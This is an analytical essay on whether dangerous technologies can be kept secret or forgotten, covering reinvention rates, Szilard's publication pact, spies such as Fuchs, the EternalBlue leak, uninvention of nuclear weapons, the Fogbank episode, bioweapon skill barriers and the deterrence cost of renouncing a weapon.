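The half-life is the time it takes for the chance of reinvention to reach one half. It equals 0.693 divided by λ. An annual probability p first converts to a rate λ by the formula λ = −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The rates below are hypothetical, one for a slow field and one for a fast one.

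| Chance of reinvention each year | λ | Half-life | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 per cent | 0.062 | about 11 years | 46 per cent |
| 18 per cent | 0.198 | about 3.5 years | 86 per cent |

A holder usually faces more than one rival. If the rivals work independently, their hazard rates add up. Three rivals with a 6 per cent chance each a year have a combined λ of about 0.186, so the half-life falls from 11 years to less than four. If a promise never to build the technology persuades one of the three to give up, the half-life rises to about five and a half years, and the holder gains roughly two years. The holder would have to influence most of its rivals, or the fastest one, to gain much more.

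A constant rate is most realistic where many people are searching for many similar things and are about equally likely to find any of them. Hidden software flaws fit this description fairly well. An intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret so that it can break into computers loses its advantage when somebody else finds the flaw and the software's maker fixes it. The agency can estimate how often this happens from past discoveries, but those depended on the tools available at the time. If searchers adopt a much better tool, such as an AI system that can examine code in bulk, the rate rises for every flaw the tool can find, and earlier estimates become too low.

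### Where a constant rate misleads

A shared scientific advance can move every rival forward at once. In early 1939 German chemists reported splitting the uranium atom, and within months physicists in several countries were thinking about bombs. Before then, the chance that any of those countries would build one soon was close to zero. A holder of the technology who had seen no rival for years might have estimated a very low rate of reinvention, and the discovery would have made that estimate useless. Adding up the rivals' separate rates would also have been wrong, because they all depended on the same discovery.

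Large projects also take a minimum time. A constant rate of reinvention would make a rival that starts work today as likely to succeed in its first year as in its eighth, which is unrealistic for a bomb. The early nuclear projects took about seven years on average, so a new project's chance of success in any given year was almost zero for several years and then rose steeply. If no rival succeeds in the first few years after a demonstration, that is therefore only weak evidence that none will.

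The holder can also change the rate of reinvention. A public test raises it by removing doubt that the technology works, and a publication such as the Smyth Report may raise it further. A holder who has kept everything secret should therefore not use the rate from a case where the first example was public.

When some rivals are more capable than others, their yearly success rate can appear to fall even if the technology has become no harder to build. Suppose that half of a large group of rivals have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding each year and the other half have a 3 per cent chance. The average in the first year is 16.5 per cent. After ten years nearly all of the faster half have succeeded, and the average among those still trying is only about 4 per cent. A similar effect may explain part of Hymans's slowdown, since several of the most capable countries that wanted a bomb had one by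 1970. A holder who looked only at recent projects would underestimate how quickly a capable country that had not wanted a bomb could build one if it changed its mind.

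## How secrecy slows the spread, and how it fails

A holder who keeps a technology secret hopes to lower the hazard rate. How well this works depends on what the holder is hiding. Rivals cannot find out by experiment how another team arranged the parts of its weapon, which approaches it tried and dropped, or how much money its government thought the project was worth. They have to steal this knowledge, guess it or work it out again. But any well-equipped laboratory can measure a fact of nature and get the same answer as the one that kept it secret.

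In 1940 two physicists in Soviet Ukraine described a nuclear bomb and proposed that their country start making an arsenal. According to the Wilson Center, they did not know that Western scientists were reaching similar conclusions in secret. The historian David Holloway pointed out in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that a secret British memorandum of that year and a Soviet calculation drew on the same published paper.

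Releasing part of a secret can also help people guess the rest. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts how physicists at the University of Pennsylvania started from the Smyth Report in 1946 and extrapolated wherever they knew enough.

### Szilard's campaign, 1939–40

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep facts about nature secret before any government was interested in them. In 1933 he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more reactions. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction wouldn't work and that secrecy was alien to science.

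In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart reconstructed what happened next from the physicists' letters and later interviews. In January 1939 news reached New York that uncharged particles called neutrons could split uranium atoms. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question, that he might later cable him about withholding results. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published their finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

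By then Fermi's and Szilard's groups had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons for each split. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority of his colleagues, and both groups asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

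Many people supported the plan to withhold papers. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* also agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan could keep anything from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication.

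Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought bombs were many years away. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power. And they thought the secret was getting out, because an American news release had wrongly suggested that the Carnegie group had already announced their main result.

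Szilard had argued that Columbia should hold back its results anyway, since its physicists would then see French results while the French could not see theirs, but his colleagues gave up on secrecy. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons for each split. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. A successful pact might have delayed this, but probably not for long, since two groups had already made the measurement independently and it was public knowledge that uranium could be split.

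The second attempt went better, mostly because of the war. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* not to print his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting the element later named plutonium, which the Nagasaki bomb used. In June two Berkeley physicists published a closely related result without seeing its importance for a bomb, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

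Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then set up a committee that read American papers on uranium before publication. It released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of physicists. Breit promised authors that the committee would record when they had submitted their work and eventually publish it, which removed a common reason to refuse. Within weeks, the committee controlled publication across the whole field without any government order. When Berkeley chemists discovered plutonium that winter, they too withheld the details until after the war, according to Inference.

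### Graphite and heavy water

The physicists also withheld a measurement of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him to keep it secret.

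In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made a similar measurement and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. German physicists then concentrated on heavy water but never obtained enough of it. Weart therefore thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the measurements and disagree that Bothe's error decided the matter. Fermi and Anderson had measured carbon's neutron absorption at 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern value, though almost certainly by luck. Bothe found 7.5, give or take 1, while a German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe's figure was too high for carbon itself but right for the graphite he had, which contained more boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons,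 than any graphite Fermi's group considered.

Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron a few months later. In a February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the impurity but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany was short of the raw materials, and the army wanted weapons ready in time for the war.

If Fermi had published in 1940, German physicists would have known earlier that pure carbon could work, and they might have searched harder for a clean supply. But American manufacturers also said they could not control the boron, until they found an unusually pure raw material and the government gave the work its highest priority. Germany seems unlikely to have done the same in 1942. The secrecy may have done more to mislead an ally, Britain, where scientists also dismissed carbon.

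MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by the researcher Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. This seems about right. Nobody could know in 1940 how badly the German project would go, so withholding the figure was a reasonable precaution even if it turned out not to matter.

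### What rivals infer from silence

When scientists in an active field suddenly stop publishing, other scientists may notice. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, found that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. The physicist Rudolf Peierls tells the story in his New York Review of Books review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

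Flerov's inference was correct, but it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw his letter, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet spies had also obtained a British government report that a bomb was feasible. The Wilson Center credits both the scientists' prodding and the intelligence reports for the small programme that Stalin started in late 1942 or early 1943. Flerov could tell from the missing papers that the Americans thought the subject worth hiding, but not how they planned to make a bomb.

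German advisers made the opposite mistake a year later. Germany had secretly developed tabun, the first nerve agent, a chemical weapon that disrupts the nervous system. In May 1943 Hitler asked Otto Ambros, a chemist who ran part of the programme, what the Allies had. Ambros thought they probably knew about nerve agents too, because the basic chemistry had been in print for decades and German specialists had noticed that American journals had stopped discussing related compounds. In fact the Allies had no tabun, and the American silence seems to have come from wartime controls on other work, including insecticides.

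The mistake may have helped the Allies, since fear of retaliation in kind was one of the reasons Germany did not use tabun. But the holder of a secret cannot count on rivals reacting that way to a gap in the journals. Such a gap gave Ambros a reason not to use a weapon Germany already had, but it made Flerov want to build one. Nobody would notice the silence of an inventor who had never published, whereas a well-known laboratory would have to keep publishing ordinary work to hide what it had stopped reporting.

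### Insiders who leak

The more people know a secret, the harder it is to keep. Suppose each insider has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none of N insiders leaks it in t years is then 0.995^(N×t). The chance of at least one leak in ten years is about 22 per cent with five insiders and over 99 per cent with a hundred. Careful selection can lower the yearly risk per insider, but a large project needs many people, and a rival will look for the least loyal of them.

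Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, worked on the American bomb as a member of the British team. In June 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950, and in 1951 a US congressional committee estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Holloway later judged that without any intelligence about the American bomb, the Soviet Union could have built its own by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

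Thieves cannot be sure that a stolen design is genuine, and checking it takes up some of the time it saves. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet project, feared that the British material was planted, and Soviet designers checked everything in Fuchs's description for themselves. They had time to do this because the reactor that made their plutonium did not start working until June 1948, three years after Fuchs delivered the design. If Soviet physicists could have completed their own design in those three years, the stolen one did little to bring the first test forward. Fuchs's information may have saved more time by helping the project's leaders decide early which factories to build.

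The Soviet Union tested an improved bomb of its own design in 1951. This supports the estimate of about two years, though by then its designers had built a copy of the American bomb and learned from it.

### Stolen software

A thief can use a stolen computer program the same day, without building the factories that a stolen bomb design requires. The United States National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, found a flaw in Microsoft's Windows and wrote a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

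In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. In May attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked files for ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June a second attack, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine, partly through the same tool. American officials blamed the Russian military and estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

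Even without a leak, rivals may learn about a secret weapon when it is used. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group of hackers, which others have linked to China, had been using versions of some NSA tools since 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have captured the tools during an American attack. Scientists can likewise learn about a nuclear weapon from the debris of a test.

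Supporters of the NSA's secrecy about EternalBlue can point to the intelligence the agency gathered with it, which outsiders cannot measure. But after the tool was stolen, the NSA could no longer control who else used it, even though the agency still had its own copy. Giving up that copy at that point would not have protected anyone.

### The *Progressive* case

A government can punish an official who leaks a secret, but it has less power over a writer who works the secret out. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on published material, visits to weapons plants and interviews with people in the industry, without access to classified documents. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that the law made such information secret from the moment anyone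 produced it.

On 26 March Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from printing the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop nuclear weapons faster. He gave more weight to the risk of nuclear war than to a delay in publication. The magazine's lawyers answered that the information was already available to anyone who looked, and that Americans needed it to judge their government's weapons policy.

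By going to court, the government had drawn attention to the article and indicated that Morland was at least partly right. Other people began to look for the same information. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of it for himself. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

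The injunction had lasted about six months. Nobody has shown that any country built a hydrogen bomb sooner because of the article, and a reader would still have lacked the materials and the means to test a design. But the government had a special law, a sympathetic judge and a technology it had largely monopolised at home, none of which a company would usually have when trying to suppress an outsider's independent work.

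### What secrecy does to later invention

Secrecy also keeps knowledge from people who would have put it to good use. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders covered many technologies, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, and the government cancelled nearly all of them in November 1945. Gross compared 6,353 patents that had been under secrecy orders with 13,131 that officials had reviewed but left open. He excluded patents from the atomic bomb project because most of those stayed secret after the war.

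Gross compared secret patents with each other. Comparing their citations with those of ordinary patents would have been misleading, because officials had chosen to hide the more important inventions, and the secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents in the same field and year. An invention from 1940 could spend five years under secrecy, whereas one from 1945 might spend only months. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which cites an earlier draft of the study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940. Inventions from the two years may have differed in other ways, but Gross found no sign that officials had changed their standard for secrecy. Patent examiners added most of the citations, so the gap suggests that fewer people went on to make inventions related to those kept secret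 for longer.

The orders also changed what companies worked on. Firms with a larger share of their patents hidden were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without government research contracts reacted most. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

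The policy did keep information out of print. New terms from the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until after the war. Enemy governments could still have learned about the inventions through spies or captured equipment, and Gross's method would not detect that.

### Defenders and information hazards

People also cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard of. Allied armies identified tabun only after capturing German shells in April 1945. If Germany had used it earlier, Allied doctors would probably have had to work out what was poisoning their patients during the attack. Owners of Windows computers were similarly exposed while the NSA kept secret the flaw it had found. Secrecy can also make a promise harder to verify, because inspectors checking that a holder has stopped may need to see what the holder wants to hide.

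In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. He distinguished several kinds. A blueprint for a bomb is a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without details, if a capable reader could develop it. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out that already public information matters. Bostrom offered these as terms for thinking about the problem and did not argue that people should generally keep such information secret.

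Al-Qaeda's interest in chemical and biological weapons is an example of an attention hazard. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote that it had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

Those who favour warning the public reply that silence also harms people, because it leaves them unprepared. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody will use a dangerous technology within ten years, causing 100 units of damage if nobody has prepared. Without a warning, the expected damage is 30 units. A public warning raises the chance to 36 per cent, because it gives some people the idea, but it also allows defenders to halve the damage, so the expected damage falls to 18. If no defence is possible, the warning raises it to 36. With these figures, a warning is worthwhile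 if it allows defenders to prevent more than a sixth of the damage.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a defence exists and whether the people most likely to cause harm already have the information. Scientists who warned in 2024 about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, had to judge both questions before anyone had created such a microbe. An inventor who publicly promises never to rebuild a terrible device has to judge them too.

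A warning can sometimes leave out the dangerous details, or go only to the people who can act on it. Security researchers often report a software flaw privately to the company that can fix it, and publish once a fix is available. This is harder with a weapon that no single company can defend against, because the holder may have to tell many governments, laboratories or hospitals, and any of them could leak the warning.

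## Whether a technology can be forgotten, and what rebuilding takes

A country that renounces a weapon can usually still make one, and its breakout time is how long that would take. If it is a few weeks, other countries may discover a broken promise too late to respond, whereas ten years would give them time to notice the work and react, so they would have less to fear from a change of mind.

The holder can lengthen its breakout time by destroying documents and equipment and by dispersing the people who used them. The added time depends on how much of their knowledge those people never wrote down.

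### The argument for uninvention

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, contrary to the common view. The physics will always be in textbooks, but designing a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which dies out unless people practise it and teach it to others. If all design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, a government that wanted the bomb back would have to repeat much of the original work, even if it still had the old drawings.

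Part of their evidence, which MacKenzie sets out again in *Knowing Machines*, comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that even these left out important physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Deciding which calculations to trust took judgement, and one designer tried and failed to set that judgement down in a classified textbook.

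A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another thought it was closer to seventy. Either way, the country could have lost most of its experience if a few dozen designers had retired without being replaced.

Earlier projects also support the argument. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists might be able to solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later, his laboratory at Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

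Soviet designers took four years to copy the American bomb from the description Klaus Fuchs had given them, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

Britain had the opposite problem, with experienced people but few papers. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory when they came home. Britain still took five years to test a bomb. Planners had expected its whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

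A country may also lose some of this skill without noticing. During a pause in American testing that began in 1958, some senior designers left, and their younger colleagues came to trust computer predictions more. When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Many of the designers had a reason to stress their own judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and argued that calculation could not replace testing. But MacKenzie notes that the minority who favoured a ban also thought judgement mattered, and so did the computer specialists, even though they might have been expected to defend their programs.

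The length of the Soviet and British projects does not show how long either country took to learn the design, because both were poorer than the United States and also had to produce their own nuclear material. MacKenzie accepts that nobody can use the historical record to separate the time spent learning the design from the time added by these other difficulties.

In every other country that had tested a bomb by the mid-1990s, the first test seems to have worked, though North Korea's first test, in 2006, was reportedly much weaker than planned. If building a bomb required judgement that only experience could provide, one would expect more newcomers to have failed. The clearest early failures came from Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose staff could read the Los Alamos papers. Its first two tests, in 1953, fizzled, and it had no success until 1955. But Livermore had deliberately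 tried something new, so its failures are better evidence of the risks of experimenting than of the difficulty of repeating a design that works.

All these cases involve a new team, whereas a country that breaks its promise would be rebuilding something it had made before. The United States had to recreate one of its own warhead materials.

### Fogbank

In 2000 the United States began refurbishing the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarines. The work required a material code-named Fogbank, which American plants had last made in the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, tried to make it again.

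The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. It had also dismantled the production plant, apart from a small pilot facility. Officials recognised the danger at the start, so they planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot facility in the meantime, and consider a substitute material.

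They carried out little of this plan. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. The agency moved money away from the pilot facility. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. An internal review of an earlier warhead project had already warned that this assumption was often wrong.

In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches. An emergency effort to fix them in time failed, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to solve them, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby.

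GAO mostly blamed management. It noted that the plant opened a year late and the warhead was a year late, and concluded that a better-run project might have avoided the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also saw the audit as evidence of mismanagement, and disputed a newspaper article that had blamed fading expertise. But the managers needed those two years only because the skill had been lost, so both explanations are partly right.

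The case suggests that a country renouncing a weapon would suffer a real but modest loss of skill. The United States lost the people, most of the records and the plant for making one material, and recovered within a decade while the rest of its weapons industry kept working. A country that had closed its whole industry would face many such problems at once, with fewer experienced people to solve them.

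### Biological weapons

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in her 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons* that people underestimate the skill needed to make biological weapons. These weapons seem easier to rebuild because they need no rare material and much of the equipment has ordinary uses, but she found that success depended on how managers ran a programme and divided the work, and on the social setting in which scientists worked.

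Laboratory workers learn much of their job by watching colleagues and asking them questions, and secrecy restricts that contact. When a procedure written by another team fails, a team may be unable to ask the people who wrote it why, or may not even know who they are. Ouagrham-Gormley therefore expects covert programmes to have more trouble than open ones in spreading know-how among their own staff.

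In her later book, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), Ouagrham-Gormley describes the Soviet programme as a case of "failed integration" and the American one as scientific progress that ended in operational failure. Turning a scientific result into a weapon requires scientists, engineers and production staff to combine what they know. She found that the same organisational problems constrained much smaller efforts, including South Africa's programme and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

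Civilian experience did not solve the problem either. George Mason University (2024), summarizing an interview with her, reports that even a thorough knowledge of civilian biology does not easily enable someone to make and use a weapon. That is encouraging for anyone relying on a country's promise to give up biological weapons, since the country can hardly close its hospitals and vaccine plants and will therefore keep its civilian expertise.

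Her work also implies that a country would take longer to rebuild in secret than in the open. A government that announced it was leaving a treaty could gather its experts in one place and let them talk, while one that was secretly violating the treaty would have to keep them apart.

### Why rebuilding is easier than inventing

The second builder knows that the technology can be built and usually knows which approach worked. MacKenzie acknowledges that this knowledge would probably survive even if the skills were lost. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also started with it.

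Related industries also preserve some of the skills. Engineers who run nuclear power stations learn to handle nuclear materials and predict how they behave, and some non-nuclear military work is useful too. A country could therefore go without weapons laboratories for fifty years and still have people who knew part of the job.

Computers have made it possible to manage without some of the lost skill. In 2000, American computer models were too crude to establish that a substitute for Fogbank would behave in the same way, but by 2007 they had improved enough for the agency to invest in a substitute.

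A rebuilder might also settle for a simpler weapon. Most programmes in the historical record aimed for advanced arsenals and took great trouble over their first weapon. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device, made fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. The danger would be greatest if they could buy nuclear material instead of producing it.

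Foreign equipment and plans have helped less than one might expect. Iraq acquired much specialised machinery before 1991 but had too few people who could use it. According to Montgomery, the centrifuge plans that A. Q. Khan stole did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions, and Libya and Iran had the same difficulty when Khan supplied them. The original owner of a technology would be better off than Iraq or Libya as long as it could still consult the people who had made those choices.

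### Whether AI can replace the missing skill

An AI system that could explain why a procedure was failing would replace some of the expertise a rebuilder loses when experienced staff leave. George Mason University reports Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs similarly argues that since the 1980s people have expected one technology after another to let untrained groups make biological weapons, but that access to technology was not the main obstacle in past programmes.

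This is a reasonable warning against hype, but past tools are an imperfect guide to AI. An AI model can at least try to answer a question about what went wrong yesterday, which a machine that copies DNA cannot do. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves noted that the line between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people build skills into machines.

In a study reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biology tasks with either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The core sequence was completed by 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it.

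If the groups were about the same size, that is four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. The estimate for individual tasks suggested that AI helped somewhat, but it was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. The firmer finding is that more than nine in ten novices failed whichever help they had, as one would expect if written advice is a poor substitute for practice.

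The trial does not show how much the more capable models of 2026 would help, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of them. It also tested novices, whereas a country rebuilding an old weapon would employ trained scientists and give them whatever records survived. Those scientists might gain more from AI because they would know what to ask and could recognise a bad answer. Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because it could also help inspectors find hidden plants. This forecast may prove wrong for technologies that need no large plant.

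### What each kind of destruction adds

Documents, equipment and people can partly replace one another, so the delay from losing one depends on what else is left. Suppose a weapon requires a special plant that takes four years to build (all figures here are invented). The old team can restart at once if it has its records, and otherwise needs a year to reconstruct them. A new team can learn only by running the plant, which takes two years with the records and four without.

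| What the holder still has | Breakout time with the plant | Breakout time without the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Old team and records | Almost none | 4 years |
| Old team only | 1 year | 4 years |
| Records only | 2 years | 6 years |
| Neither | 4 years | 8 years |

Burning the documents adds at most a year to rebuilding while the old team is available. If the plant has gone too, it adds nothing, because the team can rewrite the documents during construction. The British manual shows how much people can remember. Once the team has gone, the loss of the documents adds two years. A government that destroys its records on the day it makes its promise may therefore see little benefit for a generation.

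Destroying equipment immediately adds the most time to rebuilding, and other countries can see that the equipment is gone. It adds much less time if the country keeps a stock of the material the equipment produced. Rebuilding a large plant is hard to hide. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that American intelligence followed South Africa's nuclear programme in reasonable detail, even though the programme was small and covert.

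A government cannot destroy what its experts know, but it can give them other work, stop training successors and wait. This takes decades, since a designer who is 35 when the promise is made may be able to advise a new team forty years later. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that a country that wants its disarmament to last has to dismantle the institutions and skills as well as the materials. Keeping a research group in case it is needed again would preserve much of what the other measures were meant to remove.

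Software is harder to forget, because anyone who kept a copy can use it immediately, even if the people who wrote it have died. A lone inventor can also rebuild a device quickly while the design is simple enough to remember. Rebuilding a weapon that took thousands of people to build can take much longer, and that delay would also hold back the country that gave it up if a rival built the weapon first.

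## What restraint costs in deterrence and self-defence

A holder who promises never to rebuild a weapon may find that a rival builds it anyway. The holder then has no such weapon to answer with and may need years to make one. Its soldiers and doctors may not know how to protect people from the weapon. If the rival makes demands, the holder's diplomats have less to threaten with or offer in return. This is the strongest case against a promise, and it applies even if a frightened rival built the weapon for protection, because the holder would be just as exposed.

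How much the holder loses depends on what else it has. A country with other powerful weapons may lose little deterrence but still be badly unprepared to treat casualties, so it helps to consider deterrence, defensive knowledge and bargaining power separately.

### Deterrence in kind

A threat to retaliate with the same weapon is easy to believe because the retaliation would be no worse than the attack. Fear of such retaliation was one reason Germany did not use the nerve agent tabun. The Allies would have reduced that fear if they had convincingly renounced nerve agents.

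Those who favour restraint reply that a deterrent need not resemble the weapon it deters, as long as it can hurt the attacker. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that "the power to hurt is bargaining power", and a state can hurt an attacker in many ways. The United States kept its first atomic bombs to deter conventional armies, and the scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 thought atomic bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

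Another weapon is a poor substitute if an attacker doubts that it would be used. A government that threatened nuclear war over a small chemical attack might well be bluffing, and the attacker would know it. The substitute also fails if the new weapon could destroy it before the holder could use it. A holder with few other weapons has more to lose from a promise than a great power. Inventors and companies seldom have anyone to deter, but their promise may deprive their government of a weapon it would have wanted.

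Past wars provide some evidence of what happens when a state faces a weapon it does not have. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, counted some eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons. They include the American wars in Korea and Vietnam, Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, and Britain's with Argentina. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of them, and American nuclear weapons did not stop North Vietnam from fighting the United States for years.

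But the count starts just after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Schelling attributes some of the restraint since then to a taboo against nuclear weapons, and there would be no such taboo against a new weapon at first. Some countries without the bomb also had a nuclear-armed ally. The record is therefore more reassuring about nuclear weapons than about a weapon that nobody has used yet.

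### Defensive knowledge

People who have built and tested a weapon know how far its effects reach, what it does to its victims and what makes it fail. If the Allies had made tabun, they could have prepared tests and treatments in advance. A government with radar-jamming strips can try them on its own radar.

Defenders can often learn what they need without having the weapon. They can study a harmless substance that behaves similarly, or prepare measures that work against many threats, such as masks, air filters and spare hospital beds. Someone who holds a tool for exploiting a software flaw can give up the tool and still fix the flaw.

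Sometimes, though, defenders need a small amount of a weapon to test their detectors. A laboratory that keeps such a sample has much less than an arsenal, but it also keeps some of the ability to make one. Outsiders may find it hard to tell its work from preparation for an attack, much as the consultants of 1946 feared that peaceful atomic plants could hide the first steps towards a bomb. The holder therefore has to decide whether its promise allows samples. A promise never to make the technology in any quantity is easier for others to understand, but allowing samples preserves more defensive knowledge.

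For some weapons, a promise never to rebuild them gives up little defensive knowledge. Knowing how to build an atomic bomb, for example, does not help much in protecting a city from one. The promise weakens defence most when a defence is possible but depends on details that only the builders know.

### Bargaining power and the security dilemma

A holder can bargain with a weapon by threatening a rival with it or by offering to give it up. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs in exchange for international control. A holder that has renounced its weapon unconditionally cannot make such an offer. People who distrust disarmament often cite Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and was later invaded by Russia.

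The American nuclear monopoly produced less bargaining power than officials had hoped. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan before it had a bomb of its own, and a threat has little effect if the other side doubts it will be carried out.

Keeping or building a weapon can also make the holder less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to become more secure make other states less secure. When Germany built a large navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that it could help the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that the British navy could seize their colonies and stop their trade. Each country had reasons to fear ships that the other considered defensive.

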